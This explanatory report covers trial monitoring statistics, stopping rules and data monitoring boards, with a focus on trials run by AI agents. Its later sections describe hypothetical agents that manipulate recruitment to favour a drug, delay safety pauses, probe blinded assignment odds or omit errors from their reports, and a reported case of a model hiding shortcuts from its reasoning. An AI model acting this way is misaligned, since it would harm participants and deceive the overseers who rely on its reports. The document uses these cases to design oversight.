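Suppose two treatments are equally good, and a statistician tests for a difference at the 5% level, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If she tests once, at the end, she will get a false positive in 5% of such trials. If she tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14%. It would be 23% if each test used new patients, but each test also includes the patients from the earlier ones. With enough tests, a false positive becomes practically certain.

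Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial of two treatments that each succeed in 30% of patients. With 143 patients in each group, one treatment had succeeded in 45 and the other in 29, a statistically significant gap of 11 percentage points. At the end of the trial the difference was still 16 successes, but the groups had grown, so the gap was only 4.5 points, well within what chance would produce.

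The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians measure that evidence with a z-score, the observed difference divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level needs a z-score of 1.96. With five looks, either of these boundaries holds the overall false-positive rate to 5%:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | O'Brien-Fleming as a p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
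| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Stuart Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop a trial early, but a trial that ends with a z-score of 2.2 fails, even though that result would succeed in a trial with only one test. Under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the same trial succeeds, but only an overwhelming difference stops it at the first interim analysis. Their boundary suits most large trials, because early results are unstable and a short trial gives little information about safety.

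Both boundaries assume a fixed number of looks at fixed points, but monitoring boards meet when their members are free. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem by treating the 5% as a budget that the trial spends as results arrive, a method called alpha spending. Let *t* be the fraction of the planned outcome data already collected. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, their two best-known formulas approximate the boundaries above. For an overall rate of 5%, the amounts spent by time *t* are:

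Pocock-like: 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718*t*)

O'Brien-Fleming-like: 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96 ÷ √*t*))

Φ is the proportion of a normal curve below a given value. Halfway through the study, the first formula uses 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the second uses about 0.6. If the board meets at 53% instead of 50%, the statistician puts 0.53 into the formula and calculates a new boundary.

The method requires that the timing of interim analyses not depend on the results, a condition that software can easily break. If an agent checks the data every hour and calls for a formal analysis when one drug appears to be doing better, the formula no longer controls the false-positive rate.

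### Monitoring without a timetable

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-positive rate no matter how often anyone checks the results or why they stop the study. It relies on a result that Jean Ville published in 1939, which is easiest to understand as a bet. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, because a gambler who quits on reaching $20 leaves with no more than $1 on average.

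Software could test a new drug by pairing each patient on it with one on the old drug and setting aside the pairs in which both recover or neither does. If the drugs are equally good, the new one will win half of the remaining pairs. The software starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes 40% of what it has on the new drug each time, so its money is multiplied by 1.4 after a win and by 0.6 after a loss. If the money ever reaches $20, the software can report a difference at the 5% level, even if it has checked after every pair and nobody set an end date. Nine wins in a row would bring it to $20.66, and 11 wins with one loss to $24.30.

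This protection can make a real benefit harder to detect. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 evenly spaced looks. A conventional boundary detected a real benefit 86% of the time, and a betting test 72%. When they simulated continuous monitoring, the betting test detected the benefit more often than the conventional boundary. A badly chosen stake also weakens the betting test. The 40% stake is ideal if the new drug wins 70% of pairs, but if it wins only 55%, the software will tend to lose money even though the drug is better. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives a threshold below $20 for studies with a fixed end date, but the guarantee may not hold if monitoring continues past that date.

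Bayesian rules, which stop a trial when the probability that one treatment is better passes a set level, need the same care. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, a rule that stopped at a probability of 97.5% gave a false positive in about 13.5% of trials. They had to raise the threshold to about 99.8% to lower that rate to 2.5%.

A conventional stopping boundary is the better choice for a trial with a few scheduled review meetings. An anytime-valid test is worth its drawbacks when software checks the results continuously, but it is only valid if the software places each bet before seeing the outcome. If an agent can redefine "recovery" afterwards, Ville's result no longer applies.

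The regulatory guidance on these methods is unfinished. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft international guideline, and a list from Japan's medicines regulator, PMDA, still appeared to show it as a draft in August 2026. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) summarises another draft, on which FDA (2026) invited comments until March 13. Neither draft appears to have been final by early December 2026. Sokolova and Sokolov read the Bayesian draft as leaving room for betting tests but warn that regulators have little experience with them. A sponsor that wants to use a betting test in a drug approval trial should discuss it with the regulator first.

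### Trials that stop early exaggerate benefits

Even with a correct stopping boundary, a trial that stops early for benefit tends to overestimate the treatment's effect, because it is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. For example, if a trial has a 90% chance of detecting the benefit its planners expect, the observed benefit must be at least one and a half times that large for the trial to stop at the second O'Brien-Fleming analysis. If the planners' estimate was exactly right, every trial that stops at that analysis will overestimate the benefit by at least half.

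In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials that addressed the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the completed trials. If completed trials found that a treatment reduced deaths by 20%, a trial stopped early would typically report a reduction of about 43%. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

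Critics objected that this comparison overstates the problem. Trials that run to completion tend to be those without lucky early results, so their average effect is probably a little low. The Brazilian stroke trial also shows that an early result can hold up. Its estimate barely changed when the analysis added the patients who had joined but not yet finished follow-up, although there were only 47 of them. When a trial stops early for benefit, the safest conclusion is that the treatment probably works, but less well than reported. Under E20, sponsors should plan an estimate that corrects for early stopping, and report both the interim result and the result that includes every participant.

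### A safety rule for small numbers

Early trials of new drugs are too small for most of these boundaries, but a simple Bayesian rule can work with ten patients. Suppose the protocol treats a serious toxicity rate above 20% as unacceptable and stops the trial if the probability that the true rate exceeds 20% is above 0.90. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, as in the Thompson sampling example. After *x* cases in *n* patients, the probability is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *x*, of

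C(*n* + 1, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(*n* + 1 − *k*)

For three cases in ten patients, this gives 0.0859 + 0.2362 + 0.2953 + 0.2215, or 0.84, and the trial continues. A fourth case adds 0.1107, bringing the total to 0.95, and the trial stops. The rule also stops the trial at 2 cases in 5 patients, 5 in 15, 7 in 20 and 9 in 30. An ethics committee should ask for these case counts, since its members can judge a limit of four serious toxicities in ten patients more easily than a probability of 0.90.

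The choice of prior also affects when the study stops. A uniform prior is pessimistic because it gives an 80% probability that the drug is too toxic before anyone has taken it. A sponsor that starts from a more optimistic prior can keep the same 0.90 threshold, but more participants then have to be harmed before the study reaches it.

The more often the software applies the rule, the more trials it will stop, including some in which the true rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 10%, half the limit, a single check after the tenth patient would stop about 1% of trials, while checking after every patient would stop 16% by the tenth. Nearly two-thirds of those would stop at the first patient, because one case in one patient gives a probability of 0.96. But frequent checks also catch dangerous drugs more often. If the true rate is 40%, checking after every patient would stop 81% of trials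 by the tenth, compared with 62% for a single check after the tenth. Checking after every patient makes sense if triggering the rule leads to a pause and a review, but much less sense if it ends the trial.

### Why enrolment needs a cap

Those percentages assume that each patient's result arrives before the next patient joins. If the toxicity instead takes 14 days to become visible after the first dose, a trial that enrols one person a day will have exposed 14 people before the first signal can appear, and one in which an agent enrols 20 a day will have exposed 280.

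The toxicity rule can't be applied until results from ten patients are in. At one enrolment a day, the tenth result arrives when 23 people have taken the drug, and if 40% of them suffer serious toxicity, about nine will be harmed. At twenty a day, the first ten results all arrive on day 15, when 280 people have taken the drug. At the same toxicity rate, about 112 of them have been harmed or soon will be, and no statistical boundary could have prevented this because there were no earlier results to apply it to.

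E20 notes that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when enrolment is fast relative to the time needed to measure the outcome. Software can also hide this problem if it measures progress by the wrong quantity. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* estimates a study's progress from the fraction of participants enrolled. This works for a web page test, where people click or don't within minutes. In a drug trial whose outcome takes two weeks to measure, the same software could calculate that a 280-person study was complete before anyone had a result.

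The remedy is to limit how many people can be waiting for a result at once. If *p* is the highest toxicity rate the committee considers plausible, and *H* is the number of people it is willing to see harmed, on average, before the first result, then

people waiting at once = *H* ÷ *p*

enrolments per day = *H* ÷ (*p* × delay in days)

With *H* = 4 and *p* = 0.4, ten people may be waiting at once, so a delay of 14 days allows five enrolments a week. The delay should run from the first dose until the study can stop. If a report takes three days to arrive and halting the doses takes another day, the delay becomes 18 days and the limit falls to about four enrolments a week. A sponsor that sets an enrolment rate is also choosing a value for *H*, though few committees will enjoy making that choice explicitly.

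The cap can rise as evidence accumulates. If the first 30 people complete their 14 days without a serious toxicity, the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/30, or 10%. The same *H* then allows 40 people at once. On this schedule, a 280-person trial would have all its results in about 20 weeks, compared with four weeks if it enrolled 20 people a day.

A sixteen-week delay is a real loss to patients waiting for a good drug, but it lets researchers discover a disaster after dosing ten people instead of 280. The delay would be hard to justify for a study of reminders to brush one's teeth, but the worst plausible harm there is so mild that the committee can set *H* high enough for the cap never to take effect. The dispensing system should enforce the cap by withholding the eleventh person's first dose, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent counting correctly.

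The weak point is that somebody has to estimate before the trial how long a harm will take to appear. Animal studies and related drugs give some guidance. If a harm takes a year to develop, no practical cap will protect participants from it, and they depend on long follow-up instead.

### TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Six received the drug and two received a placebo, with about ten minutes between doses. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had appeared safe in monkeys. Within about 90 minutes all six men given the drug were ill, and within a day they were in intensive care with failing organs. All six survived.

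Staff were dosing six people an hour, and a reaction could take up to 90 minutes to become clear, so they could have dosed nine people before recognising the first reaction. The trial had only eight. If they had waited until the next day to dose a second man, probably only one would have been seriously ill. An expert group set up by the British government and led by Gordon Duff recommended leaving enough time between the first volunteers to observe a reaction. People chose the interval for convenience, without a computer, but an AI agent that optimises a clinic's appointments might do the same.

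Starting volunteers a few hours apart would not have been enough in the French trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the brain. In January 2016, six volunteers in Rennes all started on the same day, taking 50 mg daily. This was more than twice the highest repeated dose in earlier groups. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them went into hospital, where doctors at first suspected a stroke. The next morning, staff gave the other five another dose. The man in hospital died a week after he was admitted, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms.

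The harm took five days to appear, so starting one volunteer each day would still have exposed five people before the first became ill. French government inspectors criticised the company running the trial for not checking on the sick man's condition before dosing the other volunteers, and for not telling them what had happened so that they could reconsider taking part. An agent that released each day's doses on schedule could make the same mistakes, particularly if the patient had gone to a hospital whose records it couldn't read.

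Before each round, the dosing system should therefore require a recent report on everyone who has already taken the drug. If one person's condition is unknown, or a participant is in hospital for an unexplained reason, nobody should get the next dose until a doctor has looked into it. This will sometimes delay the other participants by a day because of an illness unrelated to the drug, such as appendicitis.

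### What a stop has to do

A study can continue after the agent running it is switched off. Participants may still have three weeks of tablets at home, a pharmacy may have posted more, and an automated message may remind them tomorrow to take one. If the agent also reads symptom reports, switching it off could leave nobody watching for the harm that caused the stop.

A stop for harm should first close enrolment, including for people who have consented but not yet taken a dose. It should then cancel any doses the system has scheduled, and participants should be told what to do with the tablets they have. Staff should telephone anyone who doesn't confirm that they got the message. The sponsor can time these steps when it rehearses withdrawals with invented participants, and should include that time in the delay used to set the enrolment cap.

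Stopping the drug suddenly can harm participants in the hypothetical blood pressure trial, so the protocol should list who can stop at once and who needs to taper off. It should also specify a safe dose for people to stay on until a doctor reaches them. If the problem is the agent's decisions and not the drug, participants can usually keep taking the drug while doctors set the doses. If the drug is suspect, a doctor may have to replace it the same day.

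Follow-up has to continue after the last dose. In the atabecestat trial, researchers followed participants for another six months without the drug and confirmed that it had worsened their thinking within three months, which a trial that ended with the last dose could have missed.

The records need protection from the moment the study stops. An independent copy should include the agent's exact version, instructions and logs, the readings it received, the doses it chose and any messages still waiting. Routine deletion should stop, and the agent should no longer be able to edit its own records. Otherwise the team may repair the software and then be unable to reproduce the fault.

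Stops for other reasons are less urgent. After a stop for benefit, patients on the inferior treatment should be able to switch to the better one, as the Harvard newborns did. After a stop for futility, patients can usually finish their treatment and follow-up as planned.

### Who may pause a study and who may resume it

One proposal for AI-directed studies would let the AI pause a study but allow only people to resume it. Software can detect a dangerous result while the investigator is asleep, and an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unnecessary dose. Requiring a person to restart the study also means that somebody has to examine what happened before more people are exposed.

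But pauses delay a study, and false alarms can cause many of them. Suppose a program checks the daily readings of 60 people for 26 weeks, which makes 10,920 checks. If one check in every thousand raises a false alarm, there will be about 11 false alarms. If each one pauses the whole study for two days, the study loses about 22 days, or 12% of its length. After several false alarms, the investigator may also start approving restarts without reading the reports, and so overlook a real problem.

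The program could require a second reading before it raises an alarm. This would remove many random errors, but not those from a badly fitted cuff that gives the same wrong reading twice. A better solution is to pause more of the study when the evidence of harm is stronger. One strange reading should postpone that participant's next dose increase and alert a doctor. A cluster of faints, or an unexplained death, should halt enrolment and all dose increases. The agent should not withdraw a treatment that people depend on unless it follows a plan that doctors have approved.

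Permission to pause a study also doesn't ensure that the agent will do so. An agent rewarded for finishing on time has a reason to wait for one more result, and one rewarded for successful trials could pause when its preferred drug happens to be ahead. Sokolova and Sokolov recount that the statistician Donald Berry would like a computer to adapt a trial, but by an algorithm that people have written before the trial begins. Stopping for safety should work the same way. A simple program that the agent cannot change should pause the study whenever the results cross a boundary in the protocol. The agent may pause the study earlier for a safety concern if it records its reason, but it can't prevent or delay a pause.

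The AI system should have no power to end a trial for benefit or futility. Those decisions can wait a few days while people weigh side effects, missing data and the results of other trials. ICH E20 describes the decision to stop for futility as usually not algorithmic.

If nobody responds to the alarm, the study should stay paused, with ordinary care continuing for anyone who needs it. A study that restarted itself after 24 hours without a response would have dosed the volunteers in Rennes. The protocol should name a person who can restart the study and a deputy, and neither should earn more for faster enrolment. Before restarting, that person should record what caused the alarm, whether other participants face the same danger, and what has changed. They may conclude that the alarm is too sensitive, but raising its threshold changes the protection that participants agreed to, so the ethics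 committee must approve the new threshold before the study uses it.

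## Monitoring the participants and the algorithm during the trial

A stopping rule can end a trial only for a danger that someone foresaw when writing the rule. Someone also has to check the results for unexpected dangers, and in most large trials of serious diseases a data monitoring board does this. If an algorithm chooses doses or treatments, the board has to monitor the algorithm too, because faulty software can harm participants even when the drug itself is safe.

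### What a monitoring board does

Some trials had monitoring groups in the early 1960s, but the usual model for them comes from a 1967 report to the US National Heart Institute by a committee led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg. In a trial across many hospitals, each doctor knew only her own patients, and all the doctors had a stake in the trial's success. The report recommended that outside experts review the combined results and advise whether to continue the trial.

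Most boards have at least three members, including a statistician and doctors who know the disease, and some also have an ethicist. The sponsor appoints the members, but FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which would replace guidance from 2006, recommends that they be independent of the sponsor and of the people running the trial. A written charter sets out when the board meets, what data it receives and what it can recommend. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), a guide from Advarra, a company that runs such boards, adds that the charter should specify what happens if the sponsor rejects the board's advice.

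A board meeting usually begins with an open session, in which the sponsor's staff can discuss enrolment, dropouts and missing data. The staff then leave, and the board compares deaths, side effects and benefits between the treatment groups in a closed session. The board keeps separate minutes for each session. In its report to the sponsor, the board may simply recommend that the trial continue as designed. If the board wants a change, FDA recommends that it disclose only the data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision.

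A board can give results away just by asking for data. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* explains that many boards receive data on benefit only when they ask for it, so the sponsor can infer from a request that the board is worried about safety. A simple remedy is to include the benefit data in every closed report.

FDA regulations require a data monitoring board only for emergency research in which an ethics committee lets researchers enrol people without their consent (21 CFR 50.24). FDA strongly recommends a board when participants risk death or serious harm, and NIH requires one for many of the trials it funds. A privately funded study directed by an AI system could therefore lawfully run without one.

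FDA accepts that a monitoring board may be impractical in a trial that enrols and follows people quickly, because the trial could end before the members meet. It suggests pausing before each dose increase so that the board can catch up, or appointing an independent monitor who can act sooner. An agent that recruits around the clock can make almost any trial quick. A sponsor that chose this speed shouldn't be able to use it to justify having no board, particularly when a cap on enrolment would give the members time to meet.

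### CAST and the wrong measure of success

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats, reasonably assuming that this would reduce deaths. The NIH-funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Investigators first gave each patient a drug openly and randomised only those whose irregular beats it suppressed, so the treatment had already worked in everyone who entered the comparison, by the measure doctors routinely used.

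In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, on the board's advice. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). At the placebo group's death rate, about 37 fewer of the patients on these drugs would have died.

In CAST, an agent that adjusted doses to minimise irregular heartbeats would have recorded success throughout the trial. It would also have raised the dose for patients whose irregular beats persisted, and so might have killed more of them. A board that received only the data on irregular heartbeats would have had no reason to intervene.

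The board therefore needs to track outcomes that the algorithm is not optimizing. Death is the obvious one, but a small trial may have too few deaths to compare. In the imaginary blood pressure trial, an agent could lower all 60 participants' blood pressure as intended while several of them had falls, so the board could look at faints, falls, kidney function and hospital admissions.

That trial also has no comparison group, because the agent sets everyone's dose. Before the trial starts, the members should write down how many faints they would expect if doctors were adjusting doses of the same drug. Otherwise, they may see five faints and decide that this is about normal.

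### Keeping results from the people who recruit

The people who run a trial must not know which treatment is doing better. A doctor who hears that the new drug is doing better may stop enrolling her sickest patients, for fear they will get the old one, or may judge a borderline recovery more generously. A sponsor that hears the same news may be tempted to change the trial's main outcome. Trial staff use the term "firewall" for the barrier that keeps unblinded results from them.

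An adaptive algorithm needs interim results to set the next patient's dose or odds of receiving each treatment. If the same agent also recruits patients and answers their questions, it is in the same position as a doctor who has seen those results. Suppose a sponsor rewards the agent for a successful trial of drug A, and the odds currently favour A by four to one. The agent could invite healthy candidates now and leave frail ones until the odds are more even. Each assignment would still be random, but A would look better than it is because it would be given to a larger share of the healthy patients than of the frail ones.

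Designers can separate the component that learns from the one that recruits in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the recruiting side receives | How results can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Statisticians update the odds in batches, and a separate system draws each treatment | One assignment at a time | Staff who know the treatments can estimate the odds from a run of assignments |
| A sealed program updates the odds after every result | One assignment at a time | A recruiting agent can submit invented patients and count the answers, or notice that the odds changed just after a death |
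| One agent learns and another recruits, with separate permissions | Instructions from the learning agent | The two may share a memory or log files, or an instruction to "recruit faster" may follow good results |
| One agent does both jobs | Everything | There is no firewall |

Runs of assignments can reveal which treatment the algorithm favors. If the odds are four to one in favor of treatment A, at least eight of a hospital's next ten patients will get A about 68% of the time, compared with about 5% at even odds. Blinding the staff to treatments helps, but whoever restocks the drugs may still notice which one is running out.

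Some of these leaks are easy to reduce. The assignment system can reject requests for anyone who has not signed a consent form, and a person outside the recruiting team can review its log for unusual requests. Agents can exchange fixed fields, such as a patient number and an appointment time, instead of free text. Updating the odds on a regular schedule prevents anyone from linking a change to a particular patient's result.

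The board's statistician can also look for the effects of a leak. Patients who enroll after a change in the odds should be about as ill as those who enrolled before it. If new patients are healthier each time the odds move towards A, and sicker each time the odds move back, information has probably leaked to the people recruiting them.

### Monthly updates in ICECAP

*Influence of Cooling duration on Efficacy in Cardiac Arrest Patients (ICECAP)* (Meurer, Schmitzberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that plans to enrol up to 1,800 adults who are comatose after cardiac arrest. The first 200 had equal chances of 12, 24 or 48 hours of cooling. After that, a statistical model re-estimates about once a month how recovery depends on duration, and the trial raises the chances of assigning the durations most likely to be the shortest that give the full benefit. To enrol a patient, someone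 at the hospital enters the patient's details on a website, which returns a single duration.

The nurses and the family can see how long the patient is cooled. To keep this from influencing the result, a central assessor who does not know the duration scores the patient's disability by phone or video after 90 days. The team asks families not to tell the assessor how long the cooling lasted.

The published protocol still lets some information through the firewall. The trial opens a 6-hour option only if the results look flat from 12 hours upwards, and a 60-hour or 72-hour option only if they are still improving at 48 hours. A nurse whose patient is assigned 72 hours can infer that longer cooling has looked better so far. The trial could avoid this by offering every duration from the start, but that would expose some patients to extreme durations before there was any reason to try them. The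 leak is probably the lesser problem, because a blinded assessor measures the main outcome.

An independent board appointed by NIH meets at least once a year and can recommend stopping ICECAP at any time. The monthly changes in the odds do not need the board's approval, and the trial notifies the board of each change only if the board asks. This is defensible because the approved protocol includes the rule for changing the odds. If board members had to approve every update, their judgment would become part of the algorithm, and nobody could calculate the trial's false-positive rate in advance.

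According to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs recognises that a board's recommendations may differ from what the algorithm would do. A board can also manage the planned adaptations itself, but Citeline's *Data Monitoring Committees Can Support Certain Adaptive Design Trials, US FDA Says* reports that this may be best reserved for fairly simple designs. In a complicated trial, a separate committee can handle the adaptations so that the board can concentrate on safety.

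ICECAP had enrolled about 875 people by February 2024, or roughly 19 a month. At that pace, about 115 people would join between two half-yearly reports to the board, and the odds could change six times. Half-yearly reports seem acceptable for a treatment that hospitals already use, with intensive care staff at the bedside. They would provide too little oversight of an agent that changes doses of a new drug in people's homes. In such a trial, the board should automatically receive notice of every update.

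### What went wrong in Oralytics

Oralytics, the trial of messages about brushing teeth, shows what can go wrong when a learning algorithm runs for months. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023 and a main trial that began that autumn. Participants at risk of dental disease got an electric toothbrush with sensors and an app. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each person a message, using a form of Thompson sampling that kept the chance of a message away from 0 and 100%. It updated itself every Sunday with everyone's data.

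Trella and colleagues use the term "algorithm fidelity" for two responsibilities: to protect participants and to keep the data fit for later analysis. Staff checked a dashboard every day to see whether anyone had received too many messages or too few. Automatic checks sorted faults by severity:

- Red faults endanger the participant's experience or the trial's data, for example by sending far too many messages or failing to save records. The engineers get an email at once.
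- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising. The engineers also get an email, but they have more time.
- Green faults need documenting so that analysts can allow for them later.

One yellow fault appeared as the trial grew. The algorithm's requests for data exceeded a per-minute limit, so it received empty replies and could not determine a participant's current situation. The automatic checks detected the fault, and the engineers reduced the number of requests.

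Clinical staff found another fault when they noticed on the dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that delivered its decisions had not waited long enough for the full list and had sent some phones a blank schedule. Engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

Trella and colleagues classed the blank schedules as green and reported that, by spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red faults. This fairly describes the algorithm, but the affected participants were not getting the treatment, whichever program was to blame. In a drug trial, the same fault would mean missed doses. A monitoring board should therefore grade faults by their effect on participants and leave engineers to work out which component failed.

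The trial's algorithm sent each phone a schedule for the full 70 days so that messages would continue if the connection failed. It used its best information to schedule the first two weeks, then gave each later message a 50% chance of being sent. If any step in choosing messages failed, it used 50% throughout. It stored malformed data but did not learn from them.

When the algorithm fails, a trial can safely decide at random whether to send a toothbrushing reminder, but not whether to give a blood pressure tablet. A drug trial should usually keep each participant on their last safe dose, and a doctor should take over if the fault lasts more than a few days.

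The main trial ended in July 2024. The same team later reported that it had enrolled 79 people but could analyse the data of only 72, because an engineering fault had saved the data of the other seven (9%) incorrectly. This happened even though the team had ranked failures to save data among the most serious faults and had written checks for them.

### What the board should receive

CAST's board needed to know about deaths as well as heartbeats, and the staff of Oralytics needed to know which messages had reached people's phones as well as which ones the algorithm had chosen. For the blood pressure trial, in which the agent makes 720 scheduled dose decisions, these examples suggest that each report to the board should cover:

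- **Harms:** faints, falls, kidney problems, hospital admissions and deaths, with the dose each person was taking at the time.
- **Decisions:** how often the agent raised, lowered or kept a dose, and how many people are at the 40 mg limit.
- **Delivery:** what the pharmacy dispensed and participants took, compared with what the agent ordered.
- **Refused orders:** every order that the dispensing system blocked. Fifteen blocked orders for 50 mg would have harmed nobody, but they would show that only the dispensing system was preventing an overdose.
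- **Missing data:** which readings arrived late or never, and how often the fallback took over.
- **Human action:** how often a doctor overruled the agent, and how long staff took to answer alarms.
- **Changes:** the software version, its instructions and tools, and its latest results on the original safety tests.

The report should give these counts for each participant as well as for the whole trial. If the fallback made only 36 of the 720 decisions (5%), those could still be all the decisions for three people, which would mean the agent never set a dose for any of them.

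An independent statistician should also check that the agent's decisions follow from the data. If the agent applies a fixed formula, a computer can recalculate all 720 decisions in minutes, as long as someone has saved the inputs. Oralytics saved the probabilities behind each choice, the code versions and the seeds for its random draws, partly for this purpose. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so a doctor should instead review a random sample of its decisions alongside the readings it had. If she reviews 60 and finds nothing wrong, about 35 of the 720 could still be bad, so she should review more than 60 if the drug is dangerous.

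### Whether boards need AI expertise

A board of heart specialists may not know how to interpret a change in a model's version or a falling score on its safety tests, and might accept an explanation from the supplier that an engineer would have questioned. For example, no one established that the predictions guiding treatment in three cancer trials at Duke University were unreliable until outside statisticians reanalyzed the data.

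On the other hand, AI specialists who know clinical trials are scarce, and many work for companies that sell the software. A board also exists mainly to protect patients, and a doctor can see that too many people are fainting without understanding neural networks. In Oralytics, clinical staff noticed the blank schedules by checking whether people were getting their messages, and they needed engineers only to find the cause.

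The expertise the board needs depends on the algorithm. For a dosing formula or Thompson sampling, a statistician with experience of adaptive trials is enough. If a language model acts through software tools, the board should have someone who can read its logs and question the supplier. That person could be an adviser without a vote, as on an ethics committee, but must be allowed to attend closed sessions, because the board may need the unblinded results to tell whether a fault matters. The adviser should have no financial ties to the supplier. They should also join before enrolment, because the logs may not record what the board needs unless someone asks for it early.

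### FDA's real-time trials

Regulators have begun to watch some trials as they happen. On April 28, 2026, FDA announced two "real-time" cancer trials. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is an early trial in people with small-cell lung cancer. FDA met each company beforehand to agree on the signals its reviewers would receive. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, gave the examples of a fever, a hospital stay, or a radiologist's new measurement of a tumour (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*). Reviewers do not get unrestricted access to the full trial database (Potter, 2026, *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*).

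In an ordinary trial, hospital staff copy data from medical records into a trial system, and the sponsor combines the data and later sends them to FDA. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, which is taking part in TRAVERSE, told Schell (*3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*) that under the new system data can be sent as soon as someone enters them in the source record. The data pass through software from Paradigm Health (2026), which describes itself as the initiative's sole technology provider.

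Critics worry about what FDA will do with unchecked data, since a mistyped laboratory value or a duplicated report could look like a safety problem. In *5 Critical Risks With The FDA's Real-Time Trial Monitoring*, Chew and Hauke (2026) propose allowing 48 to 72 hours to verify data unless patients need immediate protection. They also want the definitions of signals fixed before a trial starts, and note that FDA had not published the criteria for its first two trials.

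In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, the lawyers Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026) point out that repeated looks at the data can produce false positives, as with any interim analysis. They also ask how FDA could discuss a worrying result with a sponsor that is supposed to remain blinded, and what would happen if FDA and the monitoring board disagreed.

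Janet Woodcock, who used to lead FDA, doubts that most trials need real-time review. She told Potter that thousands of trials are under way and the agency has only hundreds of reviewers, while investigators and monitoring boards already watch for harm. In a blinded trial, she added, reviewers would lack the context to interpret individual events. Her objection is strong for ordinary trials but weaker where an agent makes the decisions, because the investigator may not have seen them. Even then, it is better to send the data to the monitoring board than to the regulator, because the board can compare the treatment groups.

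The initiative has made little visible progress since April. Makary and Jeremy Walsh, FDA's chief AI officer, both left soon after announcing it. FDA extended the comment period to June 29 and had planned to choose participants in August for a wider pilot, but it appears not to have published a list of them by early December. *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* (Schell, November 3) still described the initiative as two trials and a request for information, and said that any effect on the speed of drug development "remains to be demonstrated".

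That request, FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), invited suggestions for measuring how fast a trial detects and responds to safety problems and for detecting drift in a model's performance. Boards for AI-directed studies need the same measurements now, before FDA settles on them.

### When the agent writes the report

If the agent that runs a study also writes the reports for the board overseeing it, the board would depend on the agent for evidence of the agent's own mistakes. The agent has the data and could cheaply produce a clear report before each meeting, but it would omit some mistakes unintentionally. For example, if it misread a message about a faint as a complaint about tiredness, it would leave the faint out of the report.

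Training can also make a model less open about what it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by what it wrote would have thought it was behaving much better.

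Google's figures come from one training run and concern a model's reasoning, not trial reports, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages in a study of patients. But a sponsor could easily repeat the mistake by retraining its reporting agent each time a report leads to awkward questions from the board. The agent may learn to prevent the problems, or it may learn to write reports that don't raise questions. Hospitals have long had a similar problem, since nurses who expect punishment for reporting drug errors report fewer of them.

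The board therefore needs to receive source data without it passing through the agent. Source data here means what a machine or a person recorded before the agent handled it, which includes a transcript of a participant's message but not the agent's summary of it. In the blood pressure trial, the home monitors, the laboratory, the pharmacy and the hospital's admissions office could each send records directly to the board's statistician. The agent should not be able to edit or delay these records. FDA's two trials suggest that fast transfer from hospital records is feasible, although a board that relied on one company's software would still be exposed to that company's errors.

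With two sources, the statistician can estimate how many events both have missed. Suppose the agent reports 12 serious adverse events and the hospital records show 10, with 8 events on both lists. The hospital records include 8 of the agent's 12 events, or two-thirds. If they also include two-thirds of all events, the true total is about 10 ÷ ⅔, or 15. The two lists together contain 14 different events, so one event is probably missing from both.

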